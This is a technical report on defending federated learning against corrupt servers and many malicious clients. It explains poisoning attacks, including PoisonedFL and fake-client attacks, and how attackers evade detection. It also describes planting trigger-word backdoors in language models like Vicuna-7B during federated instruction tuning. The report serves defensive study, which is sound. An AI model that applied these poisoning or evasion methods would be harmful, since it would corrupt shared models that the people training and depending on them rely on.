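# Defending federated learning against a compromised server or many malicious clients without anomaly detection

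## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server merges the updates into a new model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because typed messages and photos are good training data but highly private.

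*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that used federated learning, and distinguishes two settings. Cross-device training draws on a population of a million to ten billion personal devices, each of which will probably take part only once. Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and most of them take part in every round.

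### One training round

Training repeats the same round many times. Avent and colleagues gave a usual range for cross-device systems of 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

1. The server selects a cohort, the clients for this round, at random from those that meet its conditions. A phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. A cross-device cohort has 50 to 5,000 members.
2. The server broadcasts the current parameters to the cohort, along with the program that the clients are to run.
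3. Each client trains locally. It adjusts the parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on the client's own data, and may pass over that data several times.
4. Each client uploads its update and the number of examples behind it.
5. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the model.

Write $w_t$ for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the cohort, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$ and $n_k$ for its number of examples. The new model is

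$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\,\Delta_k, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues, who named this procedure federated averaging, wrote it as an average of whole models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. They also tested whether averaging neural networks works, since this is not obvious. When they averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random parameters, the average performed poorly. When both models had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. The broadcast gives every client the same starting parameters.

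The server has to trust each client to report $\Delta_k$ and $n_k$ honestly. It never sees the data, so it cannot recompute $\Delta_k$ or verify $n_k$.

### How one update ruins the mean

Suppose a model has a single parameter and the five clients in a cohort have equal amounts of data, so every weight is 1/5. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth also sends 1.0, the mean is 1.0 and the parameter rises by 1.0. But if an attacker controls the fifth client and wants the parameter to fall by 10, it can send −54. The sum is then 4 − 54 = −50, and the mean is −10. The same attack works in a larger cohort if the attacker sends a larger negative number, about −11,000 among a thousand clients.

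Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientist's word for a participant that may behave in any way whatever.) Let the server combine the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, and let $U$ be any result the attacker would like. If client $n$ sends

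$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i ,$$

the combination equals $U$. *GuardFed* (2025), a recent paper on defences, still cites this result as the basic weakness of linear averaging. The proof lets the attacker see the honest updates first, but ignorance costs little. In the example, an attacker who guessed that the honest updates sum to 5 instead of 4 would send −55 and land on −10.2.

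Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero if it knew which client was the attacker. Capping the length of every update limits the attack without that knowledge. Suppose the server shrinks every update longer than 2 to length 2. The −54 becomes −2, the mean is 0.4, and training slows down without changing direction. But the cap only limits each client, so an attacker with enough clients can still reverse training. If three of the five clients send −2 and the two honest ones send 1.0, the mean is −0.8.

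### Two positions for an attacker

An attacker who controls the server can read every update that arrives unprotected, choose which clients take part and overwrite the model directly. Whoever supplies the model or the client software has similar power, because the clients run the program they receive. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as a supply-chain attack, in which the adversary may control the training algorithm's source code or settings. It describes robustness against supply-chain model poisoning as "a critical open problem".

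Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the server is not compromised. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that clients must still place some trust in the server. Blanchard and colleagues assumed a reliable server. Avent and colleagues noted that an attacker who compromises the server can easily corrupt the model, but set the case aside because the remedies looked much the same as in ordinary data-centre training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, lists direct manipulation of the global model among the server's powers, yet its overview of attack types still attributes attacks on the model's performance to participants alone. The omission is serious for anyone choosing a defence, because an attacker who runs the server can skip a cap or median that the server computes to restrain clients.

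The other position is at the edge, where one attacker controls many clients. Some may be real participants that the attacker has taken over (compromised clients), and others may be identities that the attacker has invented and enrolled (fake clients). An attack that uses many fake clients is called a Sybil attack. The clients can coordinate within a round or across rounds, with later clients building on what earlier ones did. How many clients an attacker could realistically control is disputed. An attacker can also hold both positions, since a dishonest server can enrol its own fake clients.

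Two papers use "centralised" for backdoor attacks that come from malicious clients rather than the server. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, studied backdoors activated by a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. They called an attack centralised when every malicious client trains on the same complete trigger, and distributed when each trains on only a piece of it. In one test on handwritten digits, 50 rounds after the attack, the distributed backdoor still worked 89% of the time and the centralised one 21%. Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat*, gave formal definitions under which a centralised attack usually involves just one compromised client. Both papers assume an honest server, so a defence that withstands a "centralised backdoor attack" may not protect against a compromised server.

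### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning, such as the −54, makes the model worse in general or stops training from converging. According to NIST, such attacks usually require control of a large percentage of clients.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues gave the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) described a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants in which 8 malicious clients were enough for the backdoor to succeed half the time. Those clients scaled up their updates to outweigh the honest ones. Attackers who could only tamper with training data needed 400 clients for the same effect. According to NIST, most backdoors fade once the malicious clients stop taking part, though attackers can make them last longer by placing them in parameters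 that training seldom uses.

The third aim is to steal client data. An update can reveal a lot about the records used to compute it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, gave the example of a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes a word's parameters only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of the update reveal which words the user recently typed. Other attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the record itself. The server is well placed for all these attacks because every update passes through it.

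### Secure aggregation

The server can compute the average from just the sum of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum while keeping the individual updates hidden. Bonawitz and colleagues' version hides each update with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the private values 5, 12 and 20, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 61 for A and B, 27 for A and C, and 44 for B and C. Within each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its value, and the other subtracts it from its own.

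- A sends 5 + 61 + 27 = 93.
- B sends 12 − 61 + 44 = −5, which wraps to 95.
- C sends 20 − 27 − 44 = −51, which wraps to 49.

The server adds 93, 95 and 49 to get 237, which wraps to 37, the true sum of 5, 12 and 20. Each message on its own looks like a random number. In a real system every parameter has its own mask, and each pair of clients generates its masks from one short shared secret.

When a phone drops out, the masks it shares with other phones no longer cancel. If C drops out before sending, the server is left with 88 when the true sum of A and B is 17. To prepare for this, each client splits its secrets into shares and gives one to every other client, so that enough surviving clients together can let the server rebuild the missing masks. But a server could then pretend that C had dropped out, collect the shares, and unmask C's message when it arrived. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore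 had each client add a second mask of its own. For any client, the server may request shares of either the pairwise masks or the second mask, and honest clients never release both.

The number of shares needed for a rebuild depends on how far the server might cheat. More than half of the clients must contribute if the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. Bonawitz and colleagues left arbitrarily malicious servers and clients to a fuller paper. The protocol was also slow with many clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identified the main bottleneck as rebuilding the masks, which takes work that grows with the square of the number of clients.

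Masks don't protect a client's value when the attacker knows all the other inputs. If B and C are fake clients controlled by the server, the server can subtract 12 and 20 from the total of 37 to get A's value, 5. Basic secure aggregation also doesn't check the updates that clients submit. A malicious client can mask a harmful update, and the server can't inspect individual updates to find it.

### Differential privacy

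Even a correct sum, or the finished model, can give something away about one person. Differential privacy limits how much. Take a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of client data that differ only in that one of them includes all the records of one extra client. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible results, write $p$ for the probability that training on $D$ ends in $\mathcal{S}$, and $p'$ for the probability that training on $D'$ does. By the definition that Avent and colleagues use, the procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every $\mathcal{S}$,

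$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} p' + \delta .$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the client's presence barely changes the odds of any result, so an observer can learn little about that client from it. Training usually achieves this by capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the total.

The same inequality also limits poisoning. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor, and suppose that training without the attacker's one client would produce such a model 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding that client can raise the probability to at most 2.7%. The bound loosens quickly as the attacker adds clients.

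In the simplest arrangement, the server adds the noise, so the guarantee depends on the server being honest. Clients can remove that dependence by adding noise to their own contributions, but this reduces accuracy much more. As a compromise, each client can add a small amount of noise, with secure aggregation ensuring that the server sees only the total, which includes all the noise.

### Where anomaly detection begins

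Anomaly detection means judging a client or an update by how far it departs from the others, or from past behaviour, and then removing it or reducing its weight. This is a poor fit for federated learning because, as McMahan and colleagues noted, no single user's data represents the whole population. An honest client's update can therefore easily differ from the rest.

Several kinds of defence avoid such judgements. Admission rules determine who may join before any updates are sent. A norm bound, like the cap of 2 in the example, is a fixed limit on the length of every client's update. Noise is added to the total regardless of who sent what. A cryptographic proof lets a client show that its update meets a stated condition, for instance that every value lies within a certain range, without revealing the update. However, if the server sets its norm bound each round from the typical length of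 the updates it has just received, it is still comparing clients.

Clustering updates and discarding the smaller cluster is anomaly detection. So is FLDetector, which *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) describes as checking whether each client's updates stay consistent from round to round. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum as a replacement for averaging. Researchers often group it with medians, but it is also anomaly detection because it gives each update an outlier score. The score is the sum of the update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one presumed attacker, it counts two neighbours. In the earlier example, the −54 scores about 6,000 and an honest 1.0 scores 0.01.

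It is less clear whether taking the median counts as anomaly detection. The median of −54, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 is 1.0, and the server computes it without labelling any client as malicious. When there are many parameters, the server takes a separate median for each, so a client whose value is extreme for one parameter may supply the median for another. But values far from the rest still lose their influence, and *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* describes the median, the trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging) and Krum as filters for anomalous updates.

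Comparison with trusted data is borderline for another reason. *GuardFed* mentions two systems, FLEvaluate and Class-Balanced FL, that test client models on data the server has collected. Malicious clients cannot skew this test by outnumbering the honest ones. But an honest client whose data differ from the server's sample may still score badly, and the defense still relies on the server to judge the models. This report therefore includes medians and trusted-data checks below, marked as borderline.

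## Deciding which attacker to plan for

Every defence in this field works only up to some limit. A median fails once malicious clients outnumber honest ones, and a cap on updates does nothing if the server that applies it is corrupt. The first design step is therefore to write down the attacker that the system must withstand. The description needs four entries:

- who may be corrupt (the server, the supplier of the client software, the clients, or some combination);
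- how many clients the attacker holds, as a share of all clients;
- how often those clients take part;
- whether a corrupt server and malicious clients may work together.

The fourth entry can override the second and third. An honest server draws cohorts at random, so an attacker with 1% of the population gets about 1% of the places. A corrupt server can choose the cohort itself, so with 49 fake clients it can fill a cohort of 50 around a single honest phone. Secure aggregation then no longer hides that phone's update, however many other honest phones are in the population.

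### What each malicious client can do

Attackers who control the same number of clients can differ greatly in strength. An attacker who can only tamper with the data on a phone has to let the genuine software compute the update, which rules out many harmful updates, while one who has broken into the phone can send any numbers. A defence that withstands the second attacker also withstands the first.

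It also matters how often the attacker sees the current model. A member of a hospital consortium receives the current parameters every round. An attacker who controls a few phones receives them only in rounds when the server picks one of those phones, and works from an out-of-date model the rest of the time.

Attackers also differ in whether they can coordinate their clients, and in whether they must choose the attack before training starts or can adjust it as the model changes. Being able to adjust the attack helps little if the attacker has only one client and that client takes part only once.

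*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes eight possible attackers, which differ in access, knowledge and timing, and judges only two realistic. One tampers with data in advance and never sees the model, while the other breaks into devices and alters their updates throughout training.

### The case for tiny shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected above all to the share of clients that earlier research assumed an attacker could control, which was up to 25% in the leading attack papers and up to 50% in defence papers. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, 25% means 250 million Android devices. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker with a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) wouldn't need to buy phones, but would have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to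 keep the malicious code compatible with the app as it changes. Someone with that much access could use it to steal logins or commit bank fraud instead of attacking the model.

Estimates based on surveys and discussions among specialists put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% of clients for attackers who tamper with data and 0.01% for those who alter updates. Nobody derived these figures by counting malicious clients in a live system. In an app with a billion users, even the lower figure would mean 100,000 malicious phones.

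The experiments covered three tasks. FEMNIST (handwritten characters) had 34,000 clients with 50 in each cohort. CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) had 1,000 clients and Purchase (shopping records) had 5,000, both with cohorts of 25. With plain averaging and no defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Tampered data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
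|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The detailed results differ from the first row. They show a FEMNIST loss of about 5 points for tampered data and 2 points for altered updates, compared with 2 and 10 respectively in the introduction. The CIFAR-10 column for altered updates also calls for caution, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

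Simple defences removed most of the remaining damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a norm bound, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum scores best. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the best attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in most settings, and the norm bound did as well as the other two rules while needing less computation. Over a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with the norm bound and did not fall with the other two. Limiting the amount of data each client trains on also worked well against data tampering, because those attackers gained strength by adding mislabelled examples, and they cannot evade a limit enforced by the client software if they have not altered it.

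Plain averaging survived because of the random draw. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the clients is three or four, and a cohort of 50 includes one of them in about one round in 200. Over the 500 rounds of the test, that makes two or three poisoned rounds. But the protection shrinks as cohorts grow. If a share $m$ of a large population is malicious, the chance that a cohort of $n$ clients includes at least one malicious client is

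$$1-(1-m)^n .$$

If $m$ = 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 0.5% with a cohort of 50 and 39% with a cohort of 5,000, which is at the upper end of the usual range of cohort sizes. One oversized update can ruin a plain average, so a large production system should not rely on random selection alone to keep malicious clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that larger cohorts made altered updates more damaging to plain averaging.

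Their scoring was also lenient. They recorded the model's best accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well and then collapsed still scored well. An operator gets that accuracy only by testing the model regularly and keeping the best version.

The study covered only untargeted poisoning, and backdoors need fewer malicious clients. The 8 malicious clients in the 2018 word-prediction experiment were exactly 0.01% of the participants. A norm bound would have restricted their scaled-up updates, but the result shows that a realistic share of malicious clients can be harmful.

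### What fake clients cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator already blocks Sybil attacks. They argued that a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. Many smaller systems may lack such checks, so an attacker could run Android emulators (programs that imitate phones) and enrol each one as a client.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the price of fake and compromised clients. In their example, an attacker rents internet-connected devices, such as traffic cameras, from a botnet for $1 each. They assumed that 1% of the devices run the target application and hold real data, so the attacker has to rent 10,000 devices to get 100 compromised clients. To get 100 fake clients, the attacker rents 100 devices and installs the application on them.

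They also proposed a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few clients and trains an image generator on their data. The generator gives the fake clients synthetic data, which the attacker can use to estimate what honest updates look like. The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 honest clients and 10% of all clients malicious. The hybrid attacker has one compromised client and 110 fake ones.

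| Rule at the server | No attack | Fake only ($112) | Hybrid ($111) | Compromised only ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76% | 49% | 34% | 33% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 82% | 48% | 34% |
| Norm bound of 0.5 | 79% | 53% | 49% | 42% |
| Norm bound of 2.0 | 84% | 26% | 10% | 10% |

Against the median, the hybrid attacker does almost as much damage as the compromised-only attacker for about 1% of the price. Multi-Krum holds up well against fake clients that know nothing about the honest data, but one compromised client undoes most of that advantage. The generator is essential. When the attacker had five compromised clients, Multi-Krum lost 47.8 points with the generator, compared with 6.5 when the attacker merely copied those clients' data to the fake ones.

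The damage depends heavily on the task. On FEMNIST with median aggregation and 10% of clients malicious, the fake attack reduced accuracy from 84% to 82% and cost $378. The hybrid attack, with four compromised clients, reduced it to 80% for $400. Using only compromised clients for the attack reduced it to 78% for $34,000. These prices are based on assumptions, since no devices were bought for the study.

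### PoisonedFL

The fake-only attack in that comparison was MPAF, which Cao and Gong published in 2022. Its fake clients pull the shared model towards a randomly initialised one that is no better than guessing. Xie, Fang and Gong presented a stronger attack, PoisonedFL, in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024). The attacker needs only fake clients and the models that the server broadcasts, with no data or updates from honest clients and no knowledge of the server's defence.

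PoisonedFL exploits the way small changes add up when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a defence lets an attacker shift a parameter by only 0.01 per round. If the direction varies at random, most shifts cancel, and after 6,000 rounds the parameter has typically moved by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{6000} \approx 0.8$. If every shift goes the same way, the total is 60. The real total is smaller because honest clients partly undo changes that harm their own results, but a limit on each round still doesn't limit the sum, so a norm bound can slow an attack without stopping it.

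The pushes in earlier attacks often partly canceled each other out. In a test on handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues found that MPAF reversed more than 35% of its pushes from one round to the next. PoisonedFL picks a random direction at the start and keeps pushing the model that way, which reduces its accuracy to that of random guessing if the model moves far enough. The attacker watches how the broadcast model moves to see whether the pushes are having an effect, and makes them smaller if they are not.

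By default, the tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. Xie and colleagues call this 20% because they count fake clients relative to genuine ones, but it is 17% of the total. Each round drew 10% of the clients. The eight defences included four that the previous section described (Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLDetector) and a norm bound. The other three were:

- FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset;
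- FLAME, which groups client models by direction and discards suspicious groups;
- FLCert, which trains separate models on separate groups of clients and lets the models vote.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers without and with the attack. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time on the three ten-class tasks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), 99% on Purchase and 98% on FEMNIST.

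| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2 → 75 | 16 → 78 | 11 → 74 | 35 → 90 | 26 → 95 |
| Median | 5 → 86 | 21 → 88 | 17 → 71 | 34 → 90 | 30 → 92 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 → 89 | 15 → 85 | 8 → 54 | 35 → 90 | 26 → 75 |
| Norm bound | 2 → 90 | 16 → 86 | 8 → 71 | 35 → 90 | 26 → 96 |
| FLTrust | 3 → 89 | 17 → 88 | 21 → 67 | 35 → 89 | 20 → 95 |
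| FLAME | 3 → 89 | 16 → 72 | 12 → 28 | 38 → 80 | 27 → 95 |
| FLCert | 3 → 88 | 17 → 72 | 18 → 44 | 38 → 90 | 25 → 92 |
| FLDetector | 5 → 90 | 21 → 90 | 17 → 99 | 34 → 90 | 30 → 91 |

On CIFAR-10, adding fake clients equal to 5% of the number of genuine clients was enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Varying the share of clients drawn each round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference.

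*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) later retested PoisonedFL on Fashion-MNIST and found much smaller effects, using 40 clients, 250 rounds and 20% malicious clients. Accuracy fell by about 4 points under Multi-Krum and FLAME, 3 under FLTrust, 21 under the median and 25 under the trimmed mean. In a simulation with 50,000 clients on another handwriting task, the losses ranged from 2 to 22 points across nine defences. The original Fashion-MNIST test ran for 6,000 rounds, and an attack whose effect accumulates achieves less in 250. The studies also used different networks and divided the data differently, so the number of rounds may not fully explain the difference. Someone assessing a defence should run the attack for as many rounds as the real system will train.

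### Where the two sides disagree

The experiments conflict less than the conclusions, and the dispute is mostly about whether an attacker can control 10% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that their own data-tampering attack could get past a norm bound when 10% of clients were malicious, but they consider 0.01% realistic for attacks that alter updates. Xie and colleagues tested no share below 1%, which is a hundred times that figure.

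That depends on the price of an identity and the number of honest clients. If each identity costs $p$ and there are $N$ honest clients, an attacker who wants fake clients to make up a share $m$ of the total must pay

$$p \times \frac{mN}{1-m} .$$

To make up 10% of the clients in an app with 10,000 honest ones, an attacker needs about 1,100 fake identities, which cost $1,100 at $1 each. With a billion honest clients, the attacker needs 111 million, which cost $111 million at $1 each or $2.8 billion at $25. Running emulators on a single machine could bring the price well below $1 per identity. An operator can raise the price by checking devices or accounts at enrolment, and Mouri and colleagues note that such checks make fake clients easier to detect. But the fake clients in the botnet example run on real hijacked devices, so checking only for genuine hardware would let them in.

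*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) agrees with the sceptics and criticises attack research for assuming that 20–50% of clients are malicious, that the same clients take part every time and that the attacker can see honest updates. PoisonedFL does not need to see honest updates, but its strongest results still require a large share of malicious clients.

Malware spread through a popular app or a corrupted software update is one way an attacker could control a large share of clients even where identities are hard to obtain. Mouri and colleagues showed that infected clients need not communicate with one another, so there is no command server for defenders to find. In their Fashion-MNIST test with 20% malicious clients, this attack reduced FLAME's accuracy by 68 points. They reject the claim that plain averaging is enough for real systems, but a test with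 20% malicious clients cannot show what happens at 0.01%. They also did not show that malware could reach 20% of a large app's users.

The second route is an insider at the company that makes the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered an insider more likely than a botnet to control a double-digit percentage of clients, but added that such an insider could probably control the server as well. They therefore set the case aside, since the research assumes an honest server. But a designer has reason to plan for a corrupt server, because in a large app the attacker most able to control many clients may be able to attack through the server instead.

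Shejwalkar and colleagues considered altered updates impractical in federations of hospitals or banks, since members sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. They also found that tampered data from a small share of patients or customers had no effect, even with plain averaging. Xie and colleagues agree that such groups are harder to attack. But with ten members of equal weight, one breached hospital supplies 10% of every cohort, so it is prudent to plan for at least one compromised member.

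The shares below are planning assumptions based on these arguments. Nobody has measured them in live systems.

| Deployment | Plausible attacker | Share of clients to plan for | How often they take part | If the server is corrupt too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard with a billion users and strong device checks | Malware on real phones, or an insider at the developer | 0.01% altering updates, 0.1% tampering with data; far more for an insider | Each phone about once, but some malicious phone in many rounds if cohorts are large | An insider may control both the server and the client software |
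| Open app with weak identity checks | Fake clients on emulators | 10–20%, or more if the app has few users | Nearly every round | The operator can enrol fake clients and choose them for the cohort |
| Home cameras and routers | A botnet with a few compromised devices and many fake clients | 10–30% | Nearly every round | A maker that runs the server can also change the devices' software |
| Ten hospitals | One breached or dishonest member | One member, or 10% | Every round | The coordinator may collude with a member to expose another's data |

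## Why looking for unusual updates is not enough

Anomaly detection works best when an honest server can read every update, the clients hold similar data and most of them are honest. But in federated learning, secure aggregation may hide individual updates from the server, honest clients often hold very different data, coordinated attackers can outnumber honest clients, and the server itself may be corrupt. These four problems weaken detection to very different degrees.

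### The server may receive only a sum

In the earlier secure aggregation example, the server could not tell whether the clients had sent 5, 12 and 20 or 0, 0 and 37, so it could not notice an unusual client. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* made this point in 2018.

The server can still test the model it builds from the sum and return to an earlier version if accuracy collapses. But it can't tell from the test which client to exclude, and a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

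Radio networks can also hide individual updates from the server, even without cryptography. In over-the-air federated learning, clients transmit at the same time and their signals add up on the way, which saves bandwidth but gives the server only the total. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Krum, FLTrust, FLDetector and FLAME cannot work in this setting because they all need individual updates. In the paper's alternative, each client calculates a few statistics about its own update, such as its length relative to the model and how far its largest 1% of values dominate it. The server turns these statistics into a trust score for each client. It accepts clients with high scores, rejects those with low scores and inspects the remaining clients' updates one by one.

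That is a poor substitute when updates are hidden for privacy, because borderline clients have to reveal theirs. An attacker who controls a client's software could also report false statistics unless the server can verify them.

Other forms of detection can still work with secure aggregation. Servers run by independent organisations can jointly compare updates that none of them can read alone, though this adds overhead. Clients can also search their own data for poisoned examples before they train.

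### Honest clients can look unusual

Some honest clients will send unusual updates, such as a children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals or a phone whose owner mixes two languages. False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of an app's million clients are malicious, the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. A detector that catches 90% of malicious clients and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest clients. Dropping all those honest clients may hardly reduce average accuracy, but their data differ most from everyone else's, so the model will serve them worse.

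A looser threshold spares those people but also lets attackers submit more unusual updates. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration of how an attacker could exploit this. In it, a single malicious client tried to make the model misclassify one chosen input with high confidence. A survey, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), describes this attacker as very restricted. The 2018 paper tested the attack against two checks, one on accuracy with validation data and one on the statistics of the updates. The checks could catch the client in every round when it only enlarged its update to outweigh the others. When it also trained the update to pass the checks, it escaped in most rounds, and a refined version of the attack escaped in almost all of them. Attackers can also hide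 malicious updates in the noise that clients add for privacy.

Varied data also helps attackers because honest updates that point in different directions partly cancel out, while attackers' coordinated updates add up. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) compromised only 0.5% of clients and planted a backdoor that worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients.

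Detectors can cope with some variety if they have a good baseline. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first 5 to 15 rounds contain no attackers. During those rounds, the server groups clients by the direction of their last-layer updates, treats the denser group as honest, and records the average and spread of its similarity scores. After that, it excludes any client whose score is too far from that average.

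The tests of GShield used 50 clients holding unevenly distributed data. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another, and the tests measured how much of the attacked class the final model still recognised. On one set of network-traffic data, with 25% malicious clients and five attack-free rounds at the start, the model recognised 77% with GShield and less than 1% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was much smaller, at 92% against 81–89%. No test went above 25% malicious clients. The attack-free start is also a strong assumption, since an attacker present from the first round helps to set the baseline.

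Another option is to compare each client with its own past, which allows a client to differ from the others as long as it is consistent. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, proposed such a detector after coordinated attackers beat all their baseline defences when more than 30% of clients were malicious. This approach suits hospitals that take part in every round, but not phones, which usually take part only once. Cross-device systems also usually have no client identifiers, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

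### When most clients are affected

In the earlier cohort of five, three malicious clients sent −2 and two honest ones sent 1.0. The median is −2. Krum, counting two neighbours for each client, gives every −2 a score of 0 and every 1.0 a score of 9, so it keeps a malicious update and discards the honest ones. A better measure of distance would not help, because the server would receive the same numbers if the three were honest and the two malicious. It needs other information to decide which group to trust.

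The same reversal can happen when every client is honest. In federated instruction tuning, several organisations train a language model together on examples of requests and good answers. Many of these examples come from users, crowd workers or public collections, where an attacker can plant poisoned ones. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, February 2026) studies this case. In the paper, $\rho$ is the share of clients whose data include any poisoned examples, and the poison ratio is the share of poisoned examples in those clients' data. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the poison ratio is 10%, three clients in ten each hold data that is 10% poisoned, so 3% of all the data is poisoned if clients hold equal amounts.

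Ten clients with similar data trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on trivia questions for 100 rounds. The backdoor was meant to make the models give the attacker's chosen output when a question contained a trigger word, which could be as ordinary as "Firstly". With 10% of the training data poisoned and no defence, it worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With a poison ratio of 2% across all clients, it still worked more than 70% of the time. With the poison ratio held at 10%, the success rate rose from less than 1% to more than 60% as the share of affected clients, $\rho$, increased from 0.1 to 0.4.

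They then tested three defences:

- Krum;
- FreqFed, which converts updates into frequency components (as audio software splits a sound into low and high notes) and uses them to pick out poisoned updates;
- FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates to the real ones and applies a robust rule such as the median to all of them.

Below $\rho = 0.5$, Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero and reduced accuracy by 1–2%. With FoundationFL, the success rate rose with $\rho$, much as it would with no defence. Above 0.5, all three failed. The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong for a test in which two of the three worked until half the clients were affected. But the clients had similar data, which makes affected clients easier to pick out than they would be in practice.

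Zhao, Hu and Liu also measured how strongly the backdoor showed up in each round's combined update, $\Delta$. They subtracted the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients to find the direction in which the backdoor pushes the model. Writing $\Delta_b$ for the part of $\Delta$ that lies along this direction, they calculated

$$\frac{\|\Delta_b\|^2}{\|\Delta-\Delta_b\|^2} .$$

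The peak value of this ratio during training was highest when $\rho$ was about 0.5. At higher $\rho$ the peak was lower, even though the backdoor was not weakening, because there were too few clean clients to show reliably what normal training looks like. At $\rho = 1$ there are no clean clients to compare with. A real server has a harder task, since it doesn't know which clients are clean.

### Searching the data instead of the updates

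Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, studied the case where every client holds some poisoned data. They gave each of 25 clients 10% poisoned data and tested four kinds of backdoor on each of four question-answering datasets. With no defence, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. FreqFed left that number at 13, and Krum reduced it to 12. ProtegoFed reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 and found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples.

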